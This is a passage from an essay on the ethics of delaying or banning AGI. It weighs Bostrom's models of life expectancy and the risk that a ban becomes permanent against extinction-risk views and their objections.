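The case for patience assumes that the delay ends. A permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If only superintelligence could give people much longer and richer lives or help them settle other worlds, a society that never built it might lose most of what it could have become. Grace has heard the same worry raised as an objection to slowing AI, that people would "build powerful AI never" and die when the sun swallows the Earth. That is billions of years away, but other disasters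 could end humanity sooner. If they posed a 0.1% risk each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand years.

A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. Officials might postpone the launch of AGI each time the date arrived, especially if they were never very old or very sick and so had little to gain from hurrying. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a strictly enforced worldwide ban would leave no competitor free to go ahead.

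Let *f* be the chance that a ban becomes permanent, and *s* the share of humanity's future value that would be lost without AGI. Leaving other costs aside, a ban that lowers extinction risk by *Δp* is worth having if

*Δp > f × s*.

Suppose the ban has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If never building AGI would lose 80% of the future's value, the ban must cut extinction risk by more than 8 percentage points. If people could do nearly as well with narrow AI and their own research, losing only 10%, a cut of just over 1 point is enough. These numbers are invented too, and *s* is especially hard to estimate because nobody knows what humans could achieve without AGI over a million years.

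However, there is good reason to keep *f* low, because people can repeal a ban as long as humanity survives. American regulators repealed their rule against strep A vaccine trials after 26 years. A ban that lasted a thousand years would be a terrible loss for everyone who died in the meantime, but would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future.

### Dark conclusions on both sides

A commenter pointed out that Bostrom's simplest model gives the same average life expectancy whether developers take a 97% chance of killing everyone or kill a randomly chosen 97% of people for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. If future people count at all, the second option is better because some people are certain to survive and can have children, yet nearly everyone would call it an atrocity.

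Bostrom replied that the model only shows when launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Both points are fair, but the simple model still favours launching at a 95% risk if waiting would not make AGI safer, and Häggström is right to find that alarming.

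The view that centres on future generations has the opposite problem. It implies that it could be right to accept millions of years of deaths from curable diseases to reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. A commenter who favours faster AI development objected that this treats the billions of people now alive as "a rounding error". If the future is large enough, the same reasoning can become fanatical and favour destroying a country to remove a tiny risk of extinction.

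What Yudkowsky wrote about nuclear war is not a reason to dismiss the fear of extinction, just as the 97% risk that Bostrom's formula allows, or some enthusiasts' threats against people who want to delay AI, are not reasons to dismiss the hope of AI medicine. The horror in each case is a reason to reject the rule behind it, which lets one total, such as years of life or the number of future people, override everything else.

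The less extreme proposals are also more alike than they sound in slogans. Bostrom stresses that his person-affecting view is only one part of a sensible ethics and that his models don't settle any policy. He favours a pause before anyone releases a superintelligence. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as wanting one built after a very long delay. The two sides disagree about how long to wait, and about whether an AGI that already exists would let anyone pause.
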